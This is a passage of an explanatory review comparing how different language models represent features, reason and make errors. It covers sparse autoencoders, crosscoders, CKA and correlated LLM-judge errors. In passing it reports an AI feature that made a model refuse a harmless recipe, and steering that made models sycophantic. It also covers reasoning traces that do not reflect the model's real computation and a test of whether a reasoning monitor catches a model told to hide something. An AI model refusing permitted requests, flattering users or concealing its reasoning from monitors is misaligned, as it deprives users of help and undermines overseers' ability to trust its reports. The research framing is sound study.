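Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much this matters in real models, including the team's model B. They trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on the sixth feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the seed for the dictionaries' starting weights differed.

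Because features have no natural order, Paulo and Belrose searched for the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, once using the encoder's vectors and once using the decoder's. They counted a feature as shared only if both searches gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this standard, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. For a dictionary of about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

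The share of unmatched features fell only slowly as more dictionaries were added. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret. One dictionary had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the closest feature in the other dictionary responded to characters embedded in longer words. If the team had trained only the second dictionary, it might have concluded that Pythia has no feature for these citations.

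Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, made a similar comparison for different dictionary sizes. They used a Google embedding model, which turns a text into a single list of numbers, and counted one-to-one matches between the decoder directions of dictionaries trained with two different seeds.

| Features in each dictionary | Matched features | Share matched |
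|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

The share of matched features falls sharply, but their number rises at every step. Going from 4,096 to 32,768 features adds about 14,300 that also appear in the other run and about 14,400 that don't.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but doesn't list the features a model truly uses. Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. They propose that activations are sums of a fixed set of *atomic* features and prove that, under this assumption, larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common. About 70% of the features in their 4,096-feature dictionaries had matches in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text also shared 26% to 59% of their features, compared with at most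 15% for principal components, the main directions of variation in each collection.

Their theory also explains why some features seem to appear and disappear as the dictionary grows. In one model, a 512-feature dictionary had a feature for words beginning with "a". A 2,048-feature dictionary had separate features for words beginning with "ab", "ap" and "as", but none for the whole group. A 131,072-feature dictionary had both kinds. Two teams that study the same model with different dictionary sizes could therefore disagree about whether a feature exists. Peng and colleagues suspect that the sparsity limit causes much of this splitting, since the effect disappeared when they let the smaller dictionaries use as many features per text as the largest.

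The proof supports the experiments only loosely. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the proof guarantees recovery of a number of atoms proportional to the square root of the dictionary's size. For 4,096 features, the square root is 64, but almost 3,000 features persisted in the experiments. The optimistic reading therefore rests mainly on the measurements, which come from two embedding models and may not hold for the inner layers of a model like GPT-2.

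### How much of the mismatch comes from the tool

When the model and data stay the same, any mismatch between dictionaries comes from the dictionary-learning method. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features each on GPT-2's seventh layer, changing only the starting weights. They counted a feature as reappearing in another dictionary if that dictionary contained a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other 95 dictionaries.

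They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The shares of stable and unstable features depended heavily on the type of dictionary. The table compares four types with similar numbers of active features.

| Type of dictionary | How it limits active features | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
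| ReLU with a penalty | penalty on total strength | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical TopK | several limits at once | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | a learned threshold for each feature | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | the 64 strongest | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The types that rebuilt the activations more accurately were also less stable. More training did not remove the instability, and the unstable share of TopK features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

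The unstable features contribute less to the model's predictions. Removing a set of stable features damaged GPT-2's next-word predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues chose that ratio because unstable features are active less often. Unstable features also tended to respond to surface patterns such as word fragments and punctuation. GPT-5 could distinguish stable from unstable features with 88% accuracy using only their written descriptions.

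Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but together they occupied much the same region of the activation space in every run. Suppose part of a model's information lies on a flat plane. One dictionary might describe it with three directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another with directions at 60°, 180° and 300°. Each set can describe every point on the plane, but the closest directions from the two sets are 60° apart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so by the usual standard the dictionaries have no feature in common.

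Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay on one plane. Dictionaries trained with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but features on the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable features, but not that it produces every unstable feature in GPT-2. For such features, the team should compare the regions that the dictionaries cover instead of requiring individual directions to match.

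They also trained dictionaries on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. The share of features that reappeared across seeds fell sharply, yet many feature descriptions still scored high on automatic tests. A convincing description is therefore weak evidence that a model learned the feature, and reappearance across seeds is better evidence.

The team should judge the overlap between GPT-2 and Pythia features against the overlap between two dictionaries of the same model. Suppose two Pythia dictionaries share 42% of their features, and a Pythia dictionary shares 30% with a GPT-2 dictionary. The overlap between the models would be about 70% of the overlap within Pythia, so the models would look more alike than the 30% alone suggests. The team has to use the same test for both figures. Directions in two separately trained models have no common axes, so the test should compare when features are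 active on the same texts.

Peng and colleagues made such a comparison between their two embedding models. Of about 131,000 features in each dictionary, roughly 11,000 (8%) had a partner whose activity correlated at 0.7 or more, and 27,000 (21%) had one at 0.5 or more. Some of the remaining mismatch must come from the tool, since the share of features that match between two seeds drops as dictionaries grow, but we can't tell how much without comparing two seeds at that size.

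### Training one dictionary on two models

A *crosscoder* avoids matching features afterwards by learning one dictionary for both models at once. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method in 2024. Each feature has a single strength *f*, which applies to both models, and a separate direction in each model, *d*ᴬ and *d*ᴮ. The crosscoder rebuilds model A's activations by adding up *f*·*d*ᴬ over all features, and B's by adding up *f*·*d*ᴮ. In the version that Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, describe, training minimises:

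error in rebuilding A + error in rebuilding B + λ · sum over features of *f* · (‖*d*ᴬ‖ + ‖*d*ᴮ‖)

Here ‖*d*‖ is the length of a direction, and λ sets how strongly training discourages active features. A feature belongs to A if its direction is long in A and has almost zero length in B. If the two lengths are similar, researchers call the feature shared.

Translating features requires activations from both models at the same point in the same text, but the models may split that text into different tokens. Researchers therefore pair activations wherever both models have read exactly the same characters. If GPT-2 splits a word into two tokens and Pythia splits it into three, researchers pair the activations at the last token of each. They can use the same procedure to fit a stitching map.

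The objective favours shared features. Suppose the dictionary has room for one more feature. A concept that both models represent would reduce the error by 1 in each, or 2 in total, while a concept found only in B would reduce B's error by 1.5. The dictionary will learn the shared concept, although the other would reduce B's error more. A small dictionary can therefore make two models look more alike than they are.

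Chaudhari and colleagues used a crosscoder to compare a dense network and a mixture-of-experts network. Both had five layers and were trained on the same billion tokens of scientific text, code and stories. A standard crosscoder labelled many features as shared even though their directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. They took this as a sign that the crosscoder exaggerates how much the models share.

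That inference is doubtful because the two models were trained independently. In the two-unit example, rotating the hidden layer by 90 degrees would put each input's activations at right angles to where they were without changing what the network computes. With hundreds of dimensions, two unrelated sets of axes almost always give cosine similarities near zero, even for a feature that both models have.

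To correct for the supposed exaggeration, they reserved part of the dictionary for shared features and forced each one to have the same direction in both models. This crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance and had 18,940 shared features, along with 3,226 found only in the dense network and 910 found only in the mixture of experts. These counts depend on where the researchers drew the boundaries, because the feature ratios formed no clearly separate groups. The researchers have not yet checked what the features mean.

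### Finding features that only one model has

To counter the bias, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) designed the *dedicated feature crosscoder*, described in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. It divides the dictionary into features for A alone, features for B alone, and shared features. It fixes the direction of each A-only feature in model B at zero. Since such a feature can't help to rebuild B, training no longer pushes it towards concepts that the models share.

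They first tested the design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, about 50 of them exclusive to each model. It recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, especially when the dictionary was too small to hold every concept. In most cases it also produced more false positives, either shared concepts labelled as exclusive or features that matched no concept.

The researchers next compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B. One feature found only in Qwen represented alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. When the researchers strengthened the feature, Qwen wrote text resembling propaganda, and when they weakened it, Qwen answered more truthfully. One feature found only in Llama represented American exceptionalism, and steering it turned a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority.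 Across 30 prompts, steering each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other.

A second comparison found a feature in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Weakening it stopped the refusals, but the model mostly invented text instead of reproducing the copyrighted work. Jiralerspong and Bricken had expected political features from earlier research but hadn't known about this one.

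The evidence that these features are exclusive comes from a separate stitching test, because the design forces every feature in the A-only part to have no effect on B, whether or not B has the same feature. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a linear map between the models, used it to translate a feature's direction, and steered both models. A language model then rated how similar the results were. The political and copyright features all received the maximum score for exclusivity, meaning the translated direction had no comparable effect in the other model.

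Even with this test, a feature that both models have could look exclusive, because the map minimises the average error over all activations and may translate a rare direction badly. Jiralerspong and Bricken treat the score as a proxy for a definitive test. They also point out that "exclusive" describes the representation, not the concept. Llama may well represent the same political ideas in some other way.

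The results also varied between training runs. Across five runs that differed in seed or in the share of the dictionary set aside for exclusive features, the Communist Party feature appeared every time, the American exceptionalism feature four times, and narrower features about subjects such as Taiwan two or three times. Most features in the exclusive parts did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The team could use the method to find candidate features, then test each one by steering. Failing to find a feature in one run is very weak evidence that the model lacks it.

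### Moving a steering vector through shared features

Jiralerspong and Bricken also used the shared part of their dictionary to translate steering vectors. They started with a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, meaning it flatters users and agrees with them too readily. They had found this direction without the crosscoder, and it wasn't one of the dictionary's 131,072 features, since its cosine similarity to the closest one was only 0.38.

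To translate the vector, they picked the shared features whose directions in Llama were most similar to it. They then averaged the same features' directions in Qwen, giving more weight to the more similar features. Adding the result to Qwen's activations made Qwen sycophantic in a very similar way.

This is good evidence that the shared features line up, at least for sycophancy. Moving a steering vector doesn't require a shared dictionary, though, because Chen and colleagues did it with a single affine map. If the team tries either method on GPT-2 and Pythia, it should choose a new strength for the translated vector and compare its effect with the effect of a random vector of the same length, because a large enough push in any direction can change a model's text.

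### One dictionary for several models

A standard crosscoder needs activations from every model to choose which features are active, so it is awkward for studying one model alone. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) designed a dictionary without this limitation and trained it on four small language models from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four share one list of features.

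During training, the method computes a strength for every feature from each model's activations, then adds up the strengths after putting the models on the same scale. The features with the highest totals become active for all four models. Half of the time, the method selects features using only one randomly chosen model's strengths, which prepares the dictionary for use with a single model. The training objective rewards each model's strengths for rebuilding that model's own activations and, after adjusting for scale, those of the other models.

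With each model working alone, the shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average, which is 96.6% of the 83.1% explained by four separate dictionaries. An ordinary crosscoder explained 57.4% under the same conditions. When Ognev and colleagues replaced a model's activations with the rebuilt ones, the KL divergence from the model's normal predictions was 0.330 with the shared dictionary, about a fifth higher than the 0.274 with the separate ones. The 96.6% figure therefore slightly overstates how well the shared dictionary performs.

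Joint training can show that one list of features is enough to describe several models fairly well, but not that the models would have had the same list without it, because joint training builds in some of the agreement. When features are selected jointly for all four models, the same features are active in each by construction. This helped an earlier shared dictionary called SPARC, whose feature strengths correlated better across models than SharedSAE's under joint selection but worse when features were selected separately for each model.

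Agreement between models is better evidence when features are selected separately for each model, though the training objective still rewards feature strengths from one model that help rebuild another's activations. The most independent evidence is that the features have similar meanings across models, which Ognev and colleagues did not train for. They wrote one description of each feature from the four models' combined activity, and these descriptions fitted each model about as well as descriptions written for separate dictionaries. They compared only features whose descriptions had already passed a clarity test, so the result is weak evidence about the rest.

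A shared dictionary can also have high explained variance and still miss the differences that matter most to the team. Common features account for most of the variance, while a feature like the copyright refusal is active on only a few kinds of text. The dictionary could leave that feature out with almost no drop in explained variance.

Ognev and colleagues can also add a new model to a finished dictionary by training only an encoder and a decoder for it, while the features and their descriptions stay the same. The models they added, some with a different architecture, came close to the quality of a separate dictionary. A team that has already labelled a large dictionary for GPT-2 could add Pythia-160M this way and reuse the labels without matching features by hand. But the finished dictionary can't represent features that only Pythia has, so to find those the team would still need a separate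 dictionary for Pythia, or a crosscoder with a part dedicated to them.

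## Comparing how models reason and where they err

Researchers can write out the algorithm a small network uses to add numbers on a clock face and compare it with another network's. They can't yet do that for a large language model answering a science question, so they look for indirect signs that two models reason alike. They check whether the models' representations match more closely on problems they solve, whether the models make the same mistakes, and whether they write similar reasoning before they answer. Each of these signs can mislead, because models can match for reasons that have little to do with how they compute.

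### Do models that represent problems alike also solve them alike?

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 problems to 16 language models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They took 200 problems from each of four datasets, covering school mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. For each problem, they recorded every model's activations at the last token of the prompt. They computed CKA for all 91 pairs of the 14 smaller models and used the two largest to check whether the results held at larger sizes.

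The average CKA was 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 problems that at least ten solved. The gap was about the same when Usama and Chang included the two largest models. If models converged because they had found the same way to reach right answers, we would expect CKA to be higher on the easier problems. That was true only in mathematics, where it was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed must work alike, but they say this needs independent testing.

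Usama and Chang also divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. CKA, a measure of how similar the models' representations are, was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. A probe trained to predict one model's correctness could predict another's with 66% accuracy. Removing the directions that best predicted correctness changed only 1.5% of the answers. They conclude that language models share a way of reading problems but not a way of solving them.

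### Which of these conclusions survive

CKA scores are high even for unrelated activations when a layer has many more units than there are inputs, and models of this size have roughly 1,500 to 5,000 units per layer. The table compares the measured scores with those the formula gives for unrelated random activations of width 2,048.

| Problems | Number | Measured CKA | CKA of unrelated activations |
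|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 201 | 0.897 | 0.91 |
| Easy | 224 | 0.830 | 0.90 |
| All | 800 | 0.612 | 0.72 |

The formula overstates the chance score for real activations, so only a shuffling test could show how much of the 0.897 is agreement beyond chance. Usama and Chang used a permutation test for the gap between hard and easy problems but did not correct the scores themselves for chance.

The difference between the two groups is more reliable than the scores themselves. The groups are almost the same size, so sample size would account for only about 0.01 of the 0.067 difference. Mutual nearest neighbours, whose chance baseline here is about 0.02, also gave a higher score for hard problems (0.645 against 0.584). The paper reports the same two figures for *k* = 5 and *k* = 10, so one of the labels is probably wrong, but the direction is the same as for CKA.

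The results for single datasets are much less reliable, because each has only 200 problems to divide between hard, medium and easy. If a layer's activations vary along about 50 directions, the CKA expected by chance is 0.56 for 40 problems and 0.33 for 100. A dataset with few hard problems could therefore show higher CKA on the hard ones, and a dataset with many could show lower CKA on them, even if the models reasoned the same way on both datasets. This might fully explain the exception for mathematics.

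The drop from 0.875 to 0.274 is hard to interpret for two reasons. All the activations come from the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any of its answer, so they can't show that models diverge while they generate text. The paper also reports a CKA of 0.917 for "deep layers", which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 unless the two figures cover different layers or pair them differently. By contrast, Roeder and colleagues' GPT-2 models were most similar in their last layers, although on a measure that ignores stretching.

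The probe beat a simple baseline by only about three points, or 25 of the 800 problems. The baseline always guesses each model's more common result ("wrong" for a model that usually fails) and is right 62.9% of the time on average. The probe could have gained those points by recognising which dataset a problem came from, since some datasets are harder for most models. The paper's methods section also doesn't describe the extra step, such as a fitted map, needed to move a probe between models of different widths.

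The 1.5% figure is based on even less evidence, because it comes from the only five problems that all 14 models solved. If every model answered all five, about one of the 70 answers changed. In a larger test on eight models, using problems that at least ten models had solved, 5.5% of the answers changed. The test's logic also has a problem, because the removed directions predict whether a model will be right, not which answer it will give. Removing them might not change the answer even in two models that reason identically.

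Untrained copies of the models had higher similarity scores than the trained ones, with a CKA of 0.864 against 0.612 and a neighbour overlap of 0.592 against 0.435. Usama and Chang take this to mean that training makes models less alike. The scores may instead reflect differences in length and format between the four datasets, which even a random network can pick up and which strongly affect CKA.

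The study still shows that a high raw CKA score on reasoning problems is almost no evidence of shared reasoning, because models that fail together score at least as high as models that succeed together, and untrained models score higher than trained ones on the full set of problems. It doesn't show that the models reason differently, either. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) reports that pairs of models with more similar representations cooperate more and produce less novel answers when they interact, and that differences in overall performance can't explain this. This is also a correlation, but it suggests that representational similarity has some bearing on what models do.

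### Measuring shared mistakes

Comparing mistakes is practical because it needs only the models' answers. Two accurate models will often agree just because both are usually right, so the measure has to subtract the agreement we would expect from accuracy alone.

Suppose models A and B each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. If their successes were independent, they would both be right on 64% of the questions (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2). The table compares these percentages with an invented result.

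| Questions out of 100 | Independent models | Models A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 72 |
| Only A right | 16 | 8 |
| Only B right | 16 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 12 |

*Error consistency*, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people, is the share of the possible excess agreement that actually occurs:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

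Here, two models agree on a question if both get it right or both get it wrong. A and B agree on 84 of 100 questions, and we would expect them to agree on 68 by chance, so the score is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. As with Cohen's kappa, 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement.

Error consistency treats any two wrong answers as agreement, even if the models choose different options. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces CAPA, a score that counts different wrong answers as disagreement. Suppose the questions have four options, and A and B choose the same wrong option on nine of the 12 questions they both miss. The observed agreement is then 72 + 9 = 81%. When independent models both miss a question, they would choose the same wrong option a third of the time, so the expected agreement is 64 + 4/3, or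 about 65.3%, and the score is 0.45. If A and B chose the same wrong option on only four of the 12, the score would be 0.31.

CAPA also uses the probability each model gives to each option. If one model gives two options 49% and 51%, and another gives them 51% and 49%, their top answers differ, but CAPA treats the models as almost identical.

### Stronger models make more similar mistakes

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both sets, and in all 14 subjects of one set. The trend was steeper among models trained to follow instructions.

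Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. They compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions from HELM, a public leaderboard. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had chosen among the wrong options at random. For 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

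Kim and colleagues then looked for what makes models give the same wrong answers. On the Hugging Face data, two models from the same company matched on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often, and two models with the same base architecture about 8 points more often. After allowing for these factors, more accurate models still shared more of their errors. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. The two are probably related in some undisclosed way, and comparing errors can reveal such a connection when the training records don't.

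Shared errors also distort automatic grading, in which one language model marks another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues describe a case in which a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right on 71% of questions and a Llama model on 67%. On multiple-choice versions with known answers, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. A team that uses a language model to grade B's answers should check a sample by hand, especially if the judge and B come from the same family.

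### Hard questions, tempting answers and bad labels

These baselines assume that all questions are equally hard and that models are equally likely to choose any wrong answer. If either assumption fails, two models can share many errors even if they have nothing else in common.

The invented result for A and B shows how. Suppose two-thirds of the questions are so easy that every model gets them right, and each model independently has a 40% chance of getting each remaining question right. On average, each model then scores 80%, both are wrong on 12 questions out of 100, and both are right on 72, as in the table. An error consistency of 0.5 may therefore mean only that the same questions are hard for both models.

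Wrong options also differ in how plausible they are, and question writers usually include at least one that looks plausible. If three-quarters of the wrong answers to a four-option question go to one option and the rest are split evenly, two independent models that both miss the question will choose the same wrong answer about 59% of the time, close to the 60% that Kim and colleagues found on HELM.

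Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, re-examined both studies with a baseline that accounts for question difficulty. (Garg also co-wrote the 2025 paper.) They used item response theory, which testing agencies use for exams. It predicts a model's chance of success on each question from the question's difficulty and the model's ability, and treats only the remaining correlation as unexplained. With this baseline, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

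But that isn't conclusive, because the method estimates each question's difficulty from the same models' answers. When Jo and colleagues used only OpenAI's models, the models' errors seemed almost unrelated, because the method classified every question they all missed as hard. The correlation reappeared as the researchers added models from other developers. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. For HELM, they could not tell whether the models are independent or so alike that the method can't detect it. On the Hugging Face data, the models fell into two clusters that matched their developers and families rather than the subjects they were good at, so the shared errors there probably come from shared origins.

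Goel and colleagues had checked the effect of difficulty differently, by comparing similarity scores on easy and hard questions. Similarity was only slightly higher on the hardest questions, so they think difficulty doesn't explain why stronger models agree more. They and the reanalysis can both be right, because the reanalysis concerns the overall level of agreement rather than how it changes as models get stronger.

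### Shared errors among recent models

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges that choose the better of two responses. Each was right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Judges from different companies shared errors about as much as three models from Google did. The errors of these leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of smaller open models.

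Adjusting for difficulty barely changed the correlation among the leading models. However, Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty by how often the smaller models failed. Those models share almost no errors with the leading ones, so their failures are a poor guide to what is hard for a leading model.

Wrong labels matter more as models improve. Suppose 4% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, and two judges each choose the truly better response 96% of the time, independently. Both will score about 92%, and their apparent errors will have a correlation of 0.46, because both are marked wrong on most of the mislabeled questions. The labels in this test may be cleaner than that, but if even a dozen of the 400 pairs were mislabeled, two independent judges scoring 92% would still show a correlation of about 0.3. The team should read the questions that both its models miss before treating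 them as shared mistakes.

Shared errors make a second opinion less useful. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much evidence as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)·ρ) independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item.

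A high correlation can also come from the way researchers define an error. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and reports error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. It defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Subtracting the same outcome from all three forecasts makes the errors correlated even if the forecasts are unrelated. If half the outcomes were "yes" and two forecasters drew unrelated random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.25, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.8. The paper also warns that the models may have seen some of the outcomes in their training data.

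The error correlation between separate runs of the same model is a useful baseline for comparing different models. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average of 0.68 on forecasting questions, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. A correlation of 0.56 between different companies' models is not much lower, although the two figures come from different tasks.

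### How models can share errors without sharing internals

Two models can make the same errors because a test has difficult questions, tempting wrong options or incorrect labels, even if the models compute in completely different ways. Training data can have the same effect. If a false claim appears on thousands of websites, an attention-based model and a model without attention may both learn it but store it in different places. Their shared error would reflect their training data and would not be evidence that their circuits are similar.

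In a small test of this kind, Goel and colleagues compared a Mamba model and a transformer of the same size, both from the Falcon family, with transformers of similar accuracy from other developers. The scores are CAPA values, where 0 means the models agree no more than their accuracy explains.

| Pair | Before instruction training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |
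| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.04 | 0.17 |

Before instruction training, the two Falcon models made the most similar mistakes, despite their different architectures. Afterward, the two transformers from different developers did. This suggests that training data and fine-tuning matter more than architecture, but architecture has some effect, because the Mamba model agreed less with Llama than the Falcon transformer did. All the similarity scores are low and come from a handful of models.

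The role of fine-tuning in correlated errors is disputed. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* attributes monoculture to training on human preferences. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned three small models with reinforcement learning to judge responses, and the average correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. They trained small adapters on frozen models, so the result is weak evidence about the much longer training that leading models receive. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge. It lists possible causes, such as unstated grading conventions, overly literal reading, shared training data and disagreement among the human graders, but its data can't separate them.

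Counting shared errors is therefore a weak test of shared internals. A better test uses questions on which different methods produce different errors. The Pizza networks and the BERT copies that relied on shared words, for example, each failed on a predictable set of inputs. If A and B both fail on exactly the questions where one method would fail, they probably use that method. For GPT-2 and Pythia-160M on the John-and-Mary task, the team could vary the order of the names and how often each appears, then record whether each model is wrong and, if so, which word it predicts.

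### Comparing written reasoning

*Reasoning models* are language models trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps, called a *trace*, before they answer. GPT-2 and Pythia-160M are too small to do this usefully, but a team could compare the traces of larger models for length, strategy and *backtracking* (abandoning one approach for another).

*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) compares five reasoning models with five ordinary ones on 100 tasks. The reasoning models were Qwen and Llama models fine-tuned on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. The reasoning models wrote 27.6 sentences on average, and the ordinary models wrote 14.4. The reasoning models also backtracked, expressed uncertainty and tested examples more often, but spent about the same share of their text on deduction. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical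 Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) finds a similar contrast in mathematics. Ordinary models work in one pass and spend most of their text carrying out a plan, while reasoning models go back and forth between exploring and checking.

These differences follow the training method more than the model family. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) compares two copies of one base model, each trained differently. The copy trained to imitate worked solutions wrote the longest traces, averaging 8,361 tokens against 7,148 for the base model, but backtracked less. The copy trained by reinforcement learning backtracked about as often as the base model overall, but less on the problems it got wrong. Models with the same architecture and starting weights can therefore write in different styles. A Qwen model and a Llama model can also acquire the same style from one teacher.

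Reasoning style also varies within a single model. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that the same model, given the same question, backtracks more, writes much longer answers and does better on mathematics when its trace begins with "Okay" or "Alright" than when it begins with "Let" or "To". The models had been trained on a mixture of step-by-step solutions and solutions that backtrack, and the opening word seems to determine which style the model uses. Before a team concludes that model A checks its work and model B doesn't, it should start both models' traces with the same words and try several openings.

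Some features of traces do correlate with success. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) looks for 28 elements of reasoning in traces from people and models. Twelve of them, such as breaking a problem into parts, were more common in correct traces from both groups. Verification also took up a larger share of the text in correct model traces. Checking may help, or models may check more on problems they already understand.

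### How much the writing reveals

A model's answer can depend on the reasoning trace it has already written. But much of the computation happens in the model's layers before it produces each word, and the trace need not describe that computation.

*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examines how reasoning models fail at counting. Of 697 traces that ended in a wrong number, 434 (62%) did not contain reasoning that led to that number. In some, the model described the task without doing any arithmetic. In others, it broke off early, contradicted its own answer, or confirmed a number that had appeared before any counting began. In the last case, at least, something other than the written steps must have produced the number.

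The evidence shows that similar traces don't prove similar reasoning, since two models could both write out a careful count and both get their number some other way. But it covers only counting, and mostly wrong answers, so we can't use it to estimate how often a correct trace in another subject reflects the real computation. A trace that breaks off early shows only that the model reached its length limit.

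A team can test whether a model uses a written step by changing that step. Suppose models A and B both write "12 × 4 = 48" on the way to a correct answer. The team replaces 48 with 46 in each trace and lets the models continue from there. If A's final answer changes to match and B's doesn't, A uses the written result, while B either computes the product again or already had the answer. Replacing 48 with another correct form, such as "forty-eight", checks whether the edit itself disturbs the model. This test works on any model whose trace the team can edit, but it only shows which written steps affect the answer. To find out how a model computes 12 × 4, the team has to look inside it.

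## Deciding which audit findings carry over to a new build

The audit of GPT-2 produced several kinds of finding, and each depends on a different property of the model. The table lists the property Pythia-160M would have to share with GPT-2 for each kind to carry over, and the easiest way to check for it.

| Finding about A | What B must share with A | Cheapest check |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural test score | The whole build, including prompt format and engine settings | Run the test again on B |
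| Probe | The direction the probe reads, and a similar range of scores | Score about 50 known harmful texts and 1,000 ordinary ones |
| Steering vector | A direction with the same effect on behaviour | Compare its effect with that of a random vector of the same length |
| Feature labels | Features that respond to the same texts | Test each label on texts that B's feature hasn't been matched to yet |
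| Circuit | The same algorithm, in parts the team can find | Repeat the substitution test on B |
| Monitor of written reasoning | Written steps that reveal how the model reached its answer | Tell B to hide something and count how often the monitor flags it |

A test score is one of the riskiest of these findings to carry over to a new build, and the easiest to measure again. McCoy and colleagues' BERT copies scored nearly the same on the standard test but very differently on the harder one, and a safety score can change when only the inference engine changes. The test itself carries over much better than the score, so the team should reuse its prompts and marking rules, starting with the prompts that A failed.

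GPT-2 and Pythia-160M do not share a base model, which makes transfer between them harder. But a new build is often a fine-tuned copy of an older one, and most of the evidence about probes concerns models related in this way.

### Probes on a model's descendants

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models from the Qwen and Llama families. The 450 training prompts came from XSTest, a set in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words. One prompt might ask how to kill a computer process and another how to kill a person. Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to two models made from the same base, a chat model and a reasoning model fine-tuned on text from DeepSeek-R1.

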